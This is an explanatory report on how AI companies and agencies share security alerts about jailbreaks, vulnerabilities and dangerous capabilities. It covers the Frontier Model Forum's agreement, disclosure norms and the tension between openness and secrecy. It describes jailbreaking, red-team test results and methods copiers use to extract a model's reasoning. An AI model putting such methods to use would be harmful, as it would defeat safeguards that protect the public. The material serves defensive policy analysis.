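# Sharing AI security alerts across borders, and the risk of spreading the dangers they describe

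## What an AI security alert contains and how it travels

An AI security alert is a warning that one organisation passes to others about a flaw in an AI system, an attack that targets or uses one, or a dangerous capability that testers have found in one. AI companies, outside researchers and government agencies send these alerts to other AI companies, security firms, public agencies, and the many businesses that run someone else's model inside their own products. Most practices for handling alerts come from computer security, where engineers have argued since the late 1980s about whom to warn and how much to disclose.

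Alerts are hard to handle because they help defenders most when they show exactly how an attack works, and anyone who reads such an alert can then try the attack. A *harmful method* is a working way to cause the harm an alert warns about. It may be an exploit (code or a procedure that takes advantage of a flaw) or a jailbreak (an input that gets an AI model to produce what its safeguards should block). *Dangerous detail* is the part of an alert, or of the fix that comes with it, that a recipient could use to obtain or rebuild the harmful method.

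### Flaws, attacks and capabilities

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF), an industry body of six large AI developers, runs a confidential channel for its members. It limits the channel to vulnerabilities, threats and "capabilities of concern", which it defines in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026).

A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use to make a system do what it should not. For example, an AI model may be vulnerable to a jailbreak, or may have been trained on poisoned data, meaning examples someone corrupted on purpose. The developer can usually address the flaw, so it makes sense to alert them first.

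When an alert concerns an attack, someone is already carrying it out. Much of the alert's value lies in its indicators, which are traces that other organisations can search for in their own records, such as a network address, a file's digital fingerprint or a pattern of account use. The FMF's category covers attempts to get into advanced models or manipulate them. Attacks carried out through a model reach more people. If a gang uses a chatbot to write fraudulent emails, the victims are banks and their customers, some of whom may not use AI at all.

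An alert may report a dangerous capability in a model that works as its developer built it. Testers might find that the model can give real help with a biological weapon or break into computer networks. There may be nothing to patch, but the developer can add safeguards or restrict access, and other developers can check whether their models have the same ability. The most sensitive part of such an alert is often the procedure the testers used to get the model to show the capability.

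Channels built for computer security are poorly suited to warnings about AI safety. The *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (2025), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), tells companies how to exchange AI warnings but excludes AI safety, meaning risks to human life, health, property or the environment. A finding that a model gives useful help with a pathogen therefore has no obvious place in it. The legal protections that CISA describes have about the same limit. A 2015 US law protects companies that share "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures", and it covers information about AI only if that information fits one of those two definitions.

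### From discovery to publication

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a team at Carnegie Mellon University, has handled software flaws since 1988. Its guide, *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, sorts the participants by role. A finder discovers the flaw and a reporter notifies the vendor, the organisation that makes the product. The vendor prepares a fix, and deployers install it on the systems they run. A coordinator may help, especially when a case involves many parties. One organisation often has several roles. For example, an AI company that hosts its own model is both vendor and deployer. When these roles are applied to AI, an alert goes through roughly eight stages.

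| Stage | What happens | Who may act |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Someone finds a flaw, notices an attack, or draws out a capability in testing | Developer's testers, outside researchers, customers, government testers |
| Checking | Someone reproduces the finding, looks for duplicates and judges how serious it is | Developer, coordinator |
| Removal of sensitive parts | Someone takes out names, customer data and some or all of the dangerous detail | Sender, coordinator |
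| Choice of recipients | The sender decides who needs to know, and how far they may pass it on | Sender, coordinator |
| Delivery | The alert goes out by meeting, email, secure website or automatic feed | Sender, coordinator, industry body |
| Action | Recipients repair the system, block the attacker or restrict access | Developer, deployers, security firms |
| Feedback | Recipients report new sightings and whether the fix worked | Deployers, other developers |
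| Publication | Someone issues a public notice | Finder, developer, coordinator |

These steps don't always happen in a fixed order. During a live attack, a company may block a network address before anyone has finished checking the report, and CISA asks its partners to share "early and often". CERT/CC reduces the process to two questions that every participant keeps asking: what should I do with this knowledge, and who else needs to know what, and when? The process ends when there is nothing left to do and nobody left to tell.

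Checking reports takes effort. CERT/CC warns that some are too vague to reproduce and that others describe problems the vendor already knows about. AI tools that find flaws add to the number of reports, and in 2026 CISA had a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle to collect the tools' reports, validate them and remove duplicates. Gold Eagle works alongside the older disclosure programmes, as the law firm Wiley explains in *AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing*.

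Senders remove names and customer data to protect the victims, and dangerous detail to protect everyone else. An agency that relays alerts may want the names removed but the dangerous detail kept. CISA anonymises what its partners send before passing it on, but in its checklist for AI incidents it asks for the adversarial prompt and the response that shows the attack worked. It asks senders to report demonstrations of little-known exploits on a separate form because they are sensitive.

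### One alert at four levels of detail

Suppose that a researcher finds a jailbreak in Heron, an invented chatbot from an invented company called Larkfield. The barest alert would give only the fact that a problem exists:

> Researchers have found a jailbreak that gets a widely used AI model to give instructions for making a toxic gas.

A defender who learns only that a problem exists can warn staff, check recent logs and call suppliers, but can't fix anything without knowing whether their own system is affected. An attacker learns that a search for the problem would succeed. That is of little use to most attackers, though it might matter to one deciding whether to spend a month looking.

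The researcher could add the affected systems:

> The jailbreak works on Heron 3 and Heron 3.5, in the app and through Larkfield's programming interface. It fails on Heron 4.

A hospital that runs Heron 3.5 can now move to Heron 4 or switch its assistant off, and organisations that use other companies' models can wait for more news. An attacker knows which product to try, and knows that the weakness will last wherever someone has not upgraded. A skilled attacker may also compare how Heron 3.5 and Heron 4 behave to find what changed.

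Next come instructions for detection:

> Look for accounts less than a week old that send more than 200 chemistry questions in an hour and share a payment card with other such accounts.

Larkfield, and any company that hosts Heron for others, can find the people using the jailbreak and close their accounts. Attackers who see the alert learn which signs to hide but almost nothing about the jailbreak itself, since these signs concern only the behaviour around it. A filter that matched the jailbreak's wording would probably catch more cases, but it would also reveal more, because anyone who has the filter can work out what kind of input it blocks.

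At the last level the researcher hands over the full working method:

> Attached: the exact input, the settings we used, how often it succeeds, and three of the model's answers.

Larkfield can use the input to reproduce the jailbreak, train the next version of its model to resist it, and check that the fix works. Rival developers can run the same input on their own models to see immediately whether they share the weakness. An attacker who gets the input has a working jailbreak without needing the skill to find one.

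Once the hospital knew which versions were affected, it had most of the information it could use, because it cannot retrain Heron. Larkfield could do fairly little until it had the full method. An unskilled attacker gains almost nothing until the last level of detail, which provides everything they need, but a skilled attacker may learn enough from the version numbers alone. The right amount of detail therefore depends heavily on who will read the alert.

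### The channels that cybersecurity built

On the evening of 2 November 1988, the Morris worm, a self-copying program named after its author, began to spread across the internet, then a research network of some 60,000 computers. By the next morning it had infected thousands of machines, mostly in the United States but also at several sites overseas. The US General Accounting Office, which investigates for Congress, described the response in *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989). Users did not know whom to tell. Many sites disconnected themselves, which kept the worm out but also cut them off from news of the repair. Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory received conflicting information about fixes and had no expert on site to say which was reliable. A warning from Harvard took 26 hours to reach the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, three miles away,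 according to *Computer Security* in Communications of the ACM.

Two scientists at DARPA, the US defence research agency, had spent those days passing partial findings between universities. Six days later they proposed a permanent team, and on 14 November the first Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) was formed at Carnegie Mellon. One of the scientists, William Scherlis, told Communications of the ACM that the team had to be a "safe focal point", where institutions could exchange information they might not want to make public. Restricted circulation was part of the design from the start. Scherlis was also glad that many more teams followed, saying of a single team for everyone that "nobody would trust that team sufficiently".

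The new teams had trouble working together, which the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) attributes in its own history to differences of language, time zone and international convention. A second worm, WANK, exposed the problem in October 1989, and the teams founded FIRST the following year to connect with one another. It later grew to 313 teams in 68 countries. Slayton and Clarke (2020) argue in *Computer Security Incident Response* that personal trust developed among people who were geographically close, while regional institutions followed political and economic alliances. If they are right, the international network for warnings is strongest between countries that were already on good terms.

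The United States next organised sharing by industry. Presidential Decision Directive 63, which Bill Clinton signed in May 1998 and which is included in the White House's *Presidential Decision Directives*, called for private companies to design an Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ISAC). The center would be responsible for "gathering, analyzing, appropriately sanitizing and disseminating" information about vulnerabilities and intrusions. The directive also ordered studies of how to share such information without exposing it to people who would misuse it, and of the consequences of sharing it with foreign entities. AI companies now face both questions. The telecommunications industry had its ISAC by early 2000, according to NSTAC, the president's advisory committee on telecommunications. Nineteen technology companies formed the fourth ISAC in January 2001, Nextgov reported in *IT firms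 join to share security information* (2001).

People who find a flaw that is not yet public usually follow coordinated disclosure. They first tell those who can fix it, then publish it after a fix or an agreed delay. CERT/CC's reason is that a public warning without a remedy can give attackers the advantage until one exists. During the delay, or embargo, a leak becomes more likely as more parties join and time passes, and someone else may find the flaw independently. Evidence that attackers are already using the flaw is a strong reason to publish sooner. Agencies from the United States, Japan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom recommended coordinated disclosure to software makers and online services in *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026).

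Security teams label a warning using the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) to control what recipients do with it. FIRST (2022) recognises four main labels, one of which has a stricter form.

| Label | Who may see the information |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED | The individual recipients and nobody else |
| TLP:AMBER | People in the recipient's organisation, and among its clients, who need to know |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know |
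| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not through public channels |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

A recipient who wants to share a warning more widely than its label allows must ask the source for permission. Teams may translate the contents of a warning but never the label, so Japanese and Dutch teams see the same wording. CISA's *Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 User Guide* (2022) says the labels have no legal force, so they rely on trust. CISA also allows an organisation that holds an AMBER+STRICT warning to use it to protect others without showing them the document. FIRST defines RED and AMBER by the risk to the privacy, reputation or operations of the organisations concerned, and it mentions misuse only when it defines CLEAR. A sender who fears that an AI warning could help a stranger build a weapon therefore has no label designed for that risk.

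Computers also exchange warnings. STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression) is a standard language for describing attacks, and TAXII (Trusted Automated Exchange of Intelligence Information) is a protocol for sending STIX records between organisations. A record may include file fingerprints, internet domains and the attacker's tactics (OASIS, *Introduction to Structured Threat Information Expression*). A fingerprint can identify exact copies of a malicious file, but a jailbreak is often text, which an attacker can reword so that its fingerprint no longer matches. Automatic systems can also lag behind the rules that people follow. CISA adopted the current TLP labels in November 2022 but planned to keep its automated feed on the previous version, which has no AMBER+STRICT label, until October 2024 (CISA, 2022).

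### Sharing, reporting and response

The Frontier Model Forum complained in May 2026 that people treat three different activities as one. *Information sharing* is a continuing exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society, mostly before anything has gone badly wrong, and it depends on trust. *Incident reporting* is a formal, one-way notice to a public authority that a specific event has occurred, which a law or an agreement usually requires. *Incident response* is containing the damage and recovering, which the affected developer's own staff normally lead.

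The same jailbreak could involve all three activities. Larkfield might warn other developers about it in March, report it to a regulator in April after someone uses it to cause serious harm, and have its engineers work nights in between. The Forum is mainly concerned that telling other developers about a near miss could oblige a company to report it to a regulator, which would lead companies to share less. The Forum adds that requiring reports does not provide the staff to act on them.

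The Frontier Model Forum told a workshop at NIST, the US standards agency, that it takes no part in mandatory reporting. Its members have an interest in separating such reporting from information sharing between companies, since reporting laws would bind them. The distinction is still useful, because a rule that suits one activity can damage the other. A regulator needs reports it can compare across companies, for instance, while a developer facing an odd new jailbreak may want to tell a rival about it before anyone knows what it is.

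### How a fix can reveal a flaw

Someone who has the old and new versions of a program can compare them, and the difference often points to the flaw. Publishing a fix may therefore increase the risk to the many people who are slow to install it. GAO found that after the Morris worm, intruders got into several systems through a hole that was already known. In one case the vendor had not supplied the fix, and in another it had, but nobody had installed it. Officials at one large vendor explained that a single fix could require about 12 different patches for the company's various machines.

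A developer that hosts its own AI model can avoid part of this problem by changing the model for everyone at once, although users may still notice which inputs have stopped working. The developer of an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run, cannot recall or repair every copy. A published fix protects those who install it, but it also gives others a clue to which attacks still work on copies without it.

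Even the fix may contain the harmful method. Developers can fix a jailbreak by training the model on many examples of it, each paired with a refusal. The Frontier Model Forum lets members use what they learn from one another to generate this kind of training data. Someone with a file of these examples could also try them as jailbreaks on any model that has not had the same training.

### Why alerts cross borders

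A company may develop a model in one country, run it on computers in another and sell access in many more. A flaw in the model concerns all those customers. Axios' *Codebook* (2025) pointed out that attackers could hack any company that runs an AI model in its own applications and fails to patch newly discovered flaws. The attackers don't need to be near the developer or the victims. Open-weight models spread further because people copy them from one another, and the developer may have no record of who has them.

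Keeping an alert in its country of origin leaves foreign users of the same model exposed, but an alert sent to every country will reach some governments and criminals who would like to use the harmful method. Companies, officials and researchers have proposed four responses. Supporters of trusted groups want a small number of leading AI companies to exchange full details in confidence, because those companies can repair the models and have the most to lose from a leak. Supporters of wide sharing want alerts to reach as many defenders as possible, because they believe attackers often find the methods anyway and small organisations suffer most when nobody tells them. Supporters of a government-run centre want a public body to collect alerts, check them and decide who receives what, because private companies have commercial reasons to keep quiet or leave others out. Supporters of withholding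 want senders to give dangerous details only to the few people who need them for a repair, because nobody can take the details back once they have spread.

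## The case for sharing among a few trusted AI companies

The few companies that build the most capable AI models are usually the first to learn how people misuse them. Their testers work with a model before its release. Afterward, users' prompts pass through the company's own systems, so its staff may notice a new jailbreak while only a few people know about it. The company can then retrain the model, adjust its filters or close accounts.

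Sharing the attacks they see helps AI companies because attackers reuse methods. A jailbreak written for Heron, an invented chatbot from Larkfield, may also work on a rival's model. *AI Integrity* (2026), a paper on hidden backdoors in AI models, argues for exchanging threat intelligence because it lets each developer learn about attack patterns that only the others have observed.

It is hard to get companies to speak candidly about jailbreaks, because an engineer who describes a serious one to a rival is admitting that a product on sale has a flaw and revealing how to exploit it. Six companies make only 15 pairs, so the people involved can know one another and notice who takes reports without giving any. That is much harder with sixty companies, which make 1,770 pairs. A small group also has fewer people who could pass a jailbreak on, although closed groups do sometimes leak.

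Some outside researchers accept the need for a closed group. In 2023 AI companies promised the White House that they would share information about emerging risks, including attempts to get around safeguards, through a common forum. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) graded the companies on those promises and noted that such a forum has to restrict who joins and what members do with what they learn.

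### What the six companies agreed

The Frontier Model Forum has had a mandate to build such a channel since its launch in July 2023. Its members' experts and lawyers spent about a year working out what the companies could tell one another and what legal protection they would need. Meanwhile, the Forum tried smaller exchanges, such as notifying researchers at other firms about jailbreaks Anthropic had published and about OpenAI's reports on misuse. By 28 March 2025, when the Forum published *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, all six members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) had signed an agreement.

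The voluntary agreement covers only vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern that are unique to the most advanced AI. The Forum worries mainly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and advanced cyberattacks. The agreement clearly covers a jailbreak that gets a model to help with a nerve agent, but does not cover a chatbot's habit of inventing court cases.

A company that receives information may use it in nine ways, which the Frontier Model Forum has listed.

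| Permitted use | What the recipient may do |
|---|---|
| Threat detection and security | Improve its detection of attackers, and compile indicators and profiles of them |
| Safe development of models | Change its training to close known safety gaps, for example with synthetic data |
| Incident response | Prepare procedures and countermeasures for particular threats |
| Model evaluations | Design tests, including simulated attacks, that look for safety and security risks |
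| Safeguards | Strengthen its defences against known attack methods |
| Safety research | Advance safety research and support independent evaluations |
| Safety guidance | Write internal policies and compliance procedures on AI safety and security |
| Monitoring and detection systems | Improve systems that notice odd behaviour, unauthorised access or misuse |
| Vulnerability assessments | Find and repair flaws in its own systems |

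Most of these uses are explicitly limited to safety and security. Suppose Larkfield tells a rival that Heron has become good at designing toxins, and explains how its testers found out. The rival may check its own models for the same ability and build a filter, but it may not use the procedure to make a better product for drug companies. This limit protects Larkfield's intellectual property. It should also help with antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, because engineers who exchange jailbreaks for a listed safety purpose can show that they were not discussing prices or release dates.

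The Forum says its legal and technical systems protect intellectual property and ensure compliance with antitrust law, but it has published little about how they work. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), a paper on direct cooperation between AI companies, found "very few public details" about the mechanism. The Forum has not said publicly who checks that a company has kept to the nine uses, or what happens if it has not. Checking would be difficult anyway, since an engineer who moves from a safety team to a product team can't forget what a rival revealed.

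### What they have exchanged

Members of the Frontier Model Forum had shared security vulnerabilities, repositories of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols by 16 February 2026, according to its *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. The repositories are the most telling example because working jailbreaks contain the dangerous details in full, and companies that compete for the same customers still shared them with one another.

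The Forum also used the channel to develop guidance and test datasets for *dual-use prompts*, requests that a defender or scientist might make as readily as an attacker. In May it also said that shared information had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms", but it did not describe any.

It also intends to try voluntary sharing with companies beyond the six, starting with other frontier developers, and to set up more channels with governments. It wants to develop tools that would help the wider field but are too sensitive to publish. Two projects in the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) give an idea of what these might look like. One is a set of 322 questions, available to safety teams, regulators and academic researchers, that tests whether a model can help solve practical problems in a virus laboratory. The other contains about 1,000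 prompts about bacterial weapons, and its release was waiting for a review of information hazards. A developer needs questions like these to find out whether its model is dangerous, but someone planning an attack could learn from them which steps matter.

Members think some information should be withheld even from a trusted group. In March 2025 the Forum proposed three tiers for the results of biological safety tests. Some results would go to the public, some only to trusted networks of experts, and some would stay private.

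The Forum has announced no new members since Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, and no results from the planned trial with outsiders.

### Sharing to stop model copying

In 2026, Forum members OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began sharing information through the Forum to detect attempts by Chinese competitors to copy their models, known as *adversarial distillation*, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg (*OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China*, 2026).

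Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers often do it with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. It becomes adversarial when someone secretly does it to another company's model, usually in breach of the terms of use. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes several methods. The copier may send the teacher difficult problems and ask for its reasoning as well as the answers. Companies usually hide a model's full reasoning, so the copier may instead ask it to criticise a sample argument, or to grade another model's work and explain the marks. Each of these requests can also be innocent, which makes copiers hard to detect. Companies that compare suspicious accounts and patterns of questions are probably more likely to detect them than one company looking only at its own traffic.

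There is a safety argument for sharing alerts about copying, in which a "student" model is trained on the output of a "teacher" model. A student trained on the teacher's best code can learn to write similar code while learning little of the teacher's reluctance to help criminals. Meserole (2026) told Congress in *The AI Security Landscape* that copying could help foreign rivals develop stronger AI more quickly, and that hackers linked to their governments could use it against the United States. If a copier released the student openly, anyone could misuse it without safeguards to stop them.

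The companies also have money at stake, since a copier can offer similar abilities without paying for all the research. Governments have tended to treat the two concerns as one. In April 2026 the White House issued a memorandum warning of "industrial-scale campaigns" by Chinese entities, and a House committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. In a commentary, LawAI describes both and questions the common assumption that distillation is theft.

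If a copier gave its student excellent safeguards and never released the files, the risk of misuse by criminals would mostly disappear. The commercial loss would be as large as before, however, and the companies would presumably still object. The sharing is therefore both a safety measure and a commercial defence, but the agreement allows uses for safety and security only. A warning about accounts that extract a model's hacking skills easily fits that limit, but it is less clear that a warning about a customer who trained a mathematics tutor on the outputs does, especially if three large suppliers then refuse to serve that customer.

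The Forum itself seems unsure what companies may legally share. Meserole, its executive director, asked Congress for clear guidance on what antitrust and export control law allows. The full *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026) adds in a footnote that guidance on adversarial distillation "would be especially valuable".

### Meserole's advice to Congress

Meserole gave this testimony to a House subcommittee on cybersecurity on 4 June 2026, when officials were alarmed by how well new models could hack. He argued that nobody should have been surprised. Early in 2025, researchers had predicted that the best score on a test of software engineering would rise from about 60% to 87% within roughly a year. The leading models reached about 80% at the start of 2026, and Anthropic's Mythos later scored 93%. AI systems had been finding unknown flaws in real software since 2024. In 2025, a Berkeley team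 found 15 using the models then available, and Google's Big Sleep agent found about 20.

If the trend was visible and officials still missed it, information was not reaching them. Meserole proposed strengthening existing channels, including developers' voluntary links with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (a US government body), the Forum's agreement, and the older ISACs. He said that building on trusted relationships would be faster and more effective than creating new institutions. The US government has proposed one new institution, an AI-ISAC, but *AI Integrity* points out that the plan focuses on critical infrastructure that uses AI and leaves out the companies that develop AI.

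He also asked for "signal rather than volume", meaning that channels should favour information recipients can act on, so that important warnings don't get lost. This is easier among six expert companies, whose engineers know roughly what the others need. But a hospital that uses Heron doesn't need the same information as Larkfield's rivals do, so a channel that carries only what its members find useful may leave out what everyone else needs.

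The officials' surprise complicates the argument. The Forum's agreement had been in force for more than a year and covered dangerous capabilities, but it ran only between companies, so the government could not have received a warning through it. Meserole could reply that this is a reason to extend the agreement. He said he was not lobbying for particular policies, though he leads one of the channels he wants to strengthen.

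### A jailbreak that reached the Treasury

A week after the hearing, an incident involving two Forum members, Amazon and Anthropic, showed how fragile trust between companies can be. Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak in Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched on 9 June, and had promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so that day, sources familiar with Amazon told Fortune (2026).

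By the following evening, the Commerce Department had used export controls to bar Anthropic from distributing the model to foreign nationals. Anthropic's chief executive had argued that the jailbreak was narrow. A source familiar with the company told Fortune that Anthropic had 90 minutes to pull the model. Customers abroad lost access to the model because of a flaw that one American company had reported to another.

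Supporters of trusted groups can be pleased with how this began, since a competitor found a flaw and quickly told the people who could fix it. Whether or not Amazon used the Forum's channel, the nine permitted uses would have done little to keep the matter private, because they limit what a company may do with information it receives, and Amazon had made this discovery itself. Other developers may now be more cautious about letting a rival's testers use a new model. But if the jailbreak had been as serious as officials feared, the government would have had good reason to want to know.

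Much of the dispute was about severity, for which the industry had no agreed measure. When Anthropic restored access worldwide, it proposed a scale from 0 to 4 for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. The score depends on how much more the jailbreak lets attackers do than their existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily attackers can obtain it. A jailbreak scores zero on the last measure if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. Secrecy therefore lowers the rating, as supporters of trusted groups would expect. This rule also lets a company get a milder rating for a flaw in its own product by persuading the person who found it to keep quiet.

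The Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* later presented a rating method with four very similar categories. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) compared the method to CVSS, the scale that security teams use to rate software flaws. Companies can use the ratings to pick out the signal that Meserole wanted and deal with the most dangerous jailbreaks first. The Forum is still testing whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar ratings, and is taking public comments until 21 December 2026.

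### What outsiders can check, and who they are

The public has very little evidence about how well the channel works. The Forum has not said how many alerts its members exchanged, how quickly recipients acted, or which flaws they fixed as a result, so outsiders can only judge members' promises. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Amazon 75% for sharing information with its peers and with governments. The score rests on statements in Amazon's own safety framework, including a pledge to share "threat patterns and indicators" through bodies such as the Forum.

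The limited independent evidence suggests that sharing has not brought members up to the same standard. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes July 2026 tests by the research organisation FAR.AI in which safeguards on models from Anthropic and OpenAI held, while those on one Google model were easily broken. This is weak evidence about the effect of sharing because the models were of different ages, but the Forum has published no stronger evidence that sharing works.

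The group could publish yearly totals without giving away any dangerous detail. An attacker would gain nothing from reading that members exchanged 80 jailbreaks in a year and that 50 of them led another company to change its model (both numbers are invented). With only six members, a detailed breakdown might reveal which company had the most trouble, but a yearly total would not.

Membership is also a problem, especially for sharing across borders. All six members are American companies, although Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. Their alerts cross borders mainly within the companies, and customers abroad benefit when a member fixes a model they use. Chinese developers, smaller companies and most developers of open-weight models are not members.

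A company some way behind the leaders could meet the Frontier Model Forum's technical requirement for membership. The Forum's *Our mission* defines a frontier model as one that outperforms every model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months. Applicants must also have a record of safety and a clear intention to contribute, and these requirements leave more room for judgement. Members' fees pay for the Forum's work, and members' representatives make up its board.

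Some of the weakest safeguards are on models that anyone can download. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports tests using 1,849 prompts that asked for help with cyberattacks. The leading open-weight model gave answers that broke the testers' rules 44% of the time. Every closed frontier model stayed below 16%, and the best two were below 1%. The companies that most need to improve may therefore be among those that receive the fewest alerts.

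Supporters of a small group reasonably argue that an alert does less good when it goes to the developer of an open-weight model, who can't repair every copy, and that each new recipient adds to the risk of a leak. The argument is less convincing for a small company that hosts its own model and could fix it the same day. The work on distillation also makes the group harder to expand, because members can hardly share their methods for catching copiers with a developer they suspect of copying their models.

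Not all of the members' plans involve a larger group. According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, the three companies intend to start their own standards body, without government oversight, by early 2027. Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that they would model it on FINRA, the private body that supervises American stockbrokers.

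The Forum replies to its critics that a narrow scope keeps companies taking part. Because the agreement covers a few well-defined risks, it can bring together the teams building the fixes and give them the information they need. The Forum argues that vague mandates send some participants too much irrelevant information while others never get the warnings they need. This is a good defence of limiting the subjects members discuss, but it doesn't explain why the public can't see a yearly total. It supports limiting membership only to the extent that newcomers would make the others less willing to talk. The Forum calls its six members a first step. Admitting twelve more developers would protect many more users, but it would raise the number of pairs of companies that have to trust each other from 15 to 153.

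## The case for sharing alerts widely

Even a Forum with eighteen members would leave out the hospital that runs Heron 3.5 and the small firm that built the hospital's assistant. Either could switch off a feature or search its logs if an alert gave it reason to. Supporters of wide sharing want alerts to reach everyone who could act on them, in any country. Nobody has a complete list of those people, so reaching them usually means publishing the alerts.

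### The argument for full disclosure

Software engineers had this argument first. Under *full disclosure*, whoever finds a flaw publishes everything about it at once, often with a working exploit. USENIX's *A Note on Security Disclosures* (2000) said most security specialists had held this principle for years, because software companies had a "notoriously bad track record" of dealing with flaws. By then a few specialists had begun to criticize it openly.

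A company that delays fixing a security flaw saves money, while its customers suffer the break-ins and may never learn what caused them. Publishing the flaw gives customers a reason to ask when it will be fixed. Researchers who studied both public and private reporting wrote for LSE that private reporting, without public pressure, may hide how urgent a fix is. An AI company that hears privately about a jailbreak faces the same temptation to delay, especially if retraining would postpone a launch.

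Supporters of full disclosure also doubt that withholding alerts keeps attackers ignorant. Anyone with an account can look for jailbreaks and quickly share them with friends. If attackers already have the method, they learn nothing from an alert, and withholding it only leaves the hospital uninformed.

### Swire's conditions

Computer experts often say there is "no security through obscurity", but a Second World War slogan was "loose lips sink ships". In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), the American law professor Peter Swire tried to work out when each is right. He asked how much disclosure would help attackers and how much it would help defenders, which gave him four cases.

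| | Helps defenders a lot | Helps defenders little |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Open source: publish | Public domain: secrecy gains almost nothing |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Information sharing: weigh the benefit against the risk | Military: keep it secret |

Swire expected openness to be the better policy more often in computer security than in military security, because attackers can easily test firewalls, mass-market programs and encryption again and again. An earlier draft, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001), illustrates the effect of repeated attacks with a pit covered in leaves. A trespasser may well fall in the first time. Anyone who survives will walk round the pit next time and may tell others where it is, though the owner can regain some surprise by digging new pits between visits. Secrecy therefore works best when attackers get few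 tries, learn little from each, can't share what they learn, and face a defence that keeps changing.

The open-source view assumes that disclosure gives attackers little or no help, leads to better defences, and spreads those defences to others who need them. Swire thought that one or more of these assumptions often fails. Disclosure does the most good when a product has many users, nobody can warn only the friendly ones, and nobody can order them all to install a fix. A military commander, by contrast, knows who the defenders are and can give them orders.

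It is hard to judge how much attackers already know. Swire compared the problem to a stock market, where prices may already reflect what investors know. In a comment on security specialist Adam Shostack's blog, he accepted that the comparison might understate the case for disclosure. An investor needs better information than everyone else to beat the market, but a hacker may need only enough to start, and can then keep trying until something works.

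When Swire posted the article to a mailing list for supporters of full disclosure, Aitel (2004), of the security firm Immunity, objected that it treated computers too much like physical property. Aitel thought the paper might do harm and suggested not publishing it. People know whether someone stole their chair today, Aitel argued, but not whether someone hacked them. That difference strengthens the argument for warnings, since victims who can't detect a hack have to hear about it from somebody else.

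Swire also expected organisations to keep too much secret. The 2001 draft argued that companies with monopoly power hide more than is good for society, and that government agencies do the same because they face no competition. Swire's follow-up, *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, distinguished between wanting to hide information from attackers and wanting to hide it from rivals. Customers who aren't told about a flaw can't easily tell which motive was behind the decision.

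### Hosted and open-weight models

Attackers can send a hosted model such as Heron thousands of prompts, learn from every refusal and share what works. Keeping quiet about a jailbreak therefore may not keep it rare for long, although Larkfield can slow attackers by closing their accounts. Larkfield can also change the model for everybody at once, which gives it something like the commander's authority. Until it repairs Heron, Swire's conditions favour telling Larkfield everything and telling customers enough to protect themselves. After the repair, publishing the jailbreak does less harm and lets other developers learn from it, though attackers may try it on unrepaired models.

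Someone who downloads an open-weight model can attack it in private, where the developer can't read logs or close an account. The developer also can't reach every copy. Swire thought disclosure was most useful in these circumstances, and his argument holds for many flaws. For example, if a hidden backdoor lets strangers take over any assistant built on the model, a hospital running one will want to know and has strong reason to act.

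The argument is much weaker when the person running the model is the attacker. Swire counted a product's users among its defenders, but someone who downloaded a model to write malicious software doesn't want to install better safeguards. Publishing a way around the existing safeguards would help that person's imitators without fixing anything. A warning to the likely victims could still help, and it wouldn't need to include the method.

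### Passing a flaw to every developer it affects

Full disclosure needs little organisation, since whoever finds a flaw only has to post it publicly. Longpre and colleagues (2025), in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, propose a more orderly system for AI. They argue that companies' own testing is not enough, and that the systems for outsiders to report AI flaws are far less developed than those in software security.

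They first want researchers to use a standard report, which would make flaws easier to reproduce and rank. This matters more for AI than for ordinary software because a model may give different answers to the same question. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, point out that a flaw in a model has to meet a standard of statistical validity. Larkfield would learn far more from a report that a jailbreak worked on Heron in 43 of 100 attempts than from a screenshot of one bad answer.

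Longpre and colleagues also want AI companies to accept reports of many kinds of flaw and to give researchers a *safe harbour*, a promise not to take legal action against those who work in good faith and follow agreed rules. If Larkfield's terms of use forbid attempts to get around its safeguards, a researcher who reports a jailbreak admits to breaking those terms. Without a safe harbour, the researcher may say nothing or post the jailbreak anonymously.

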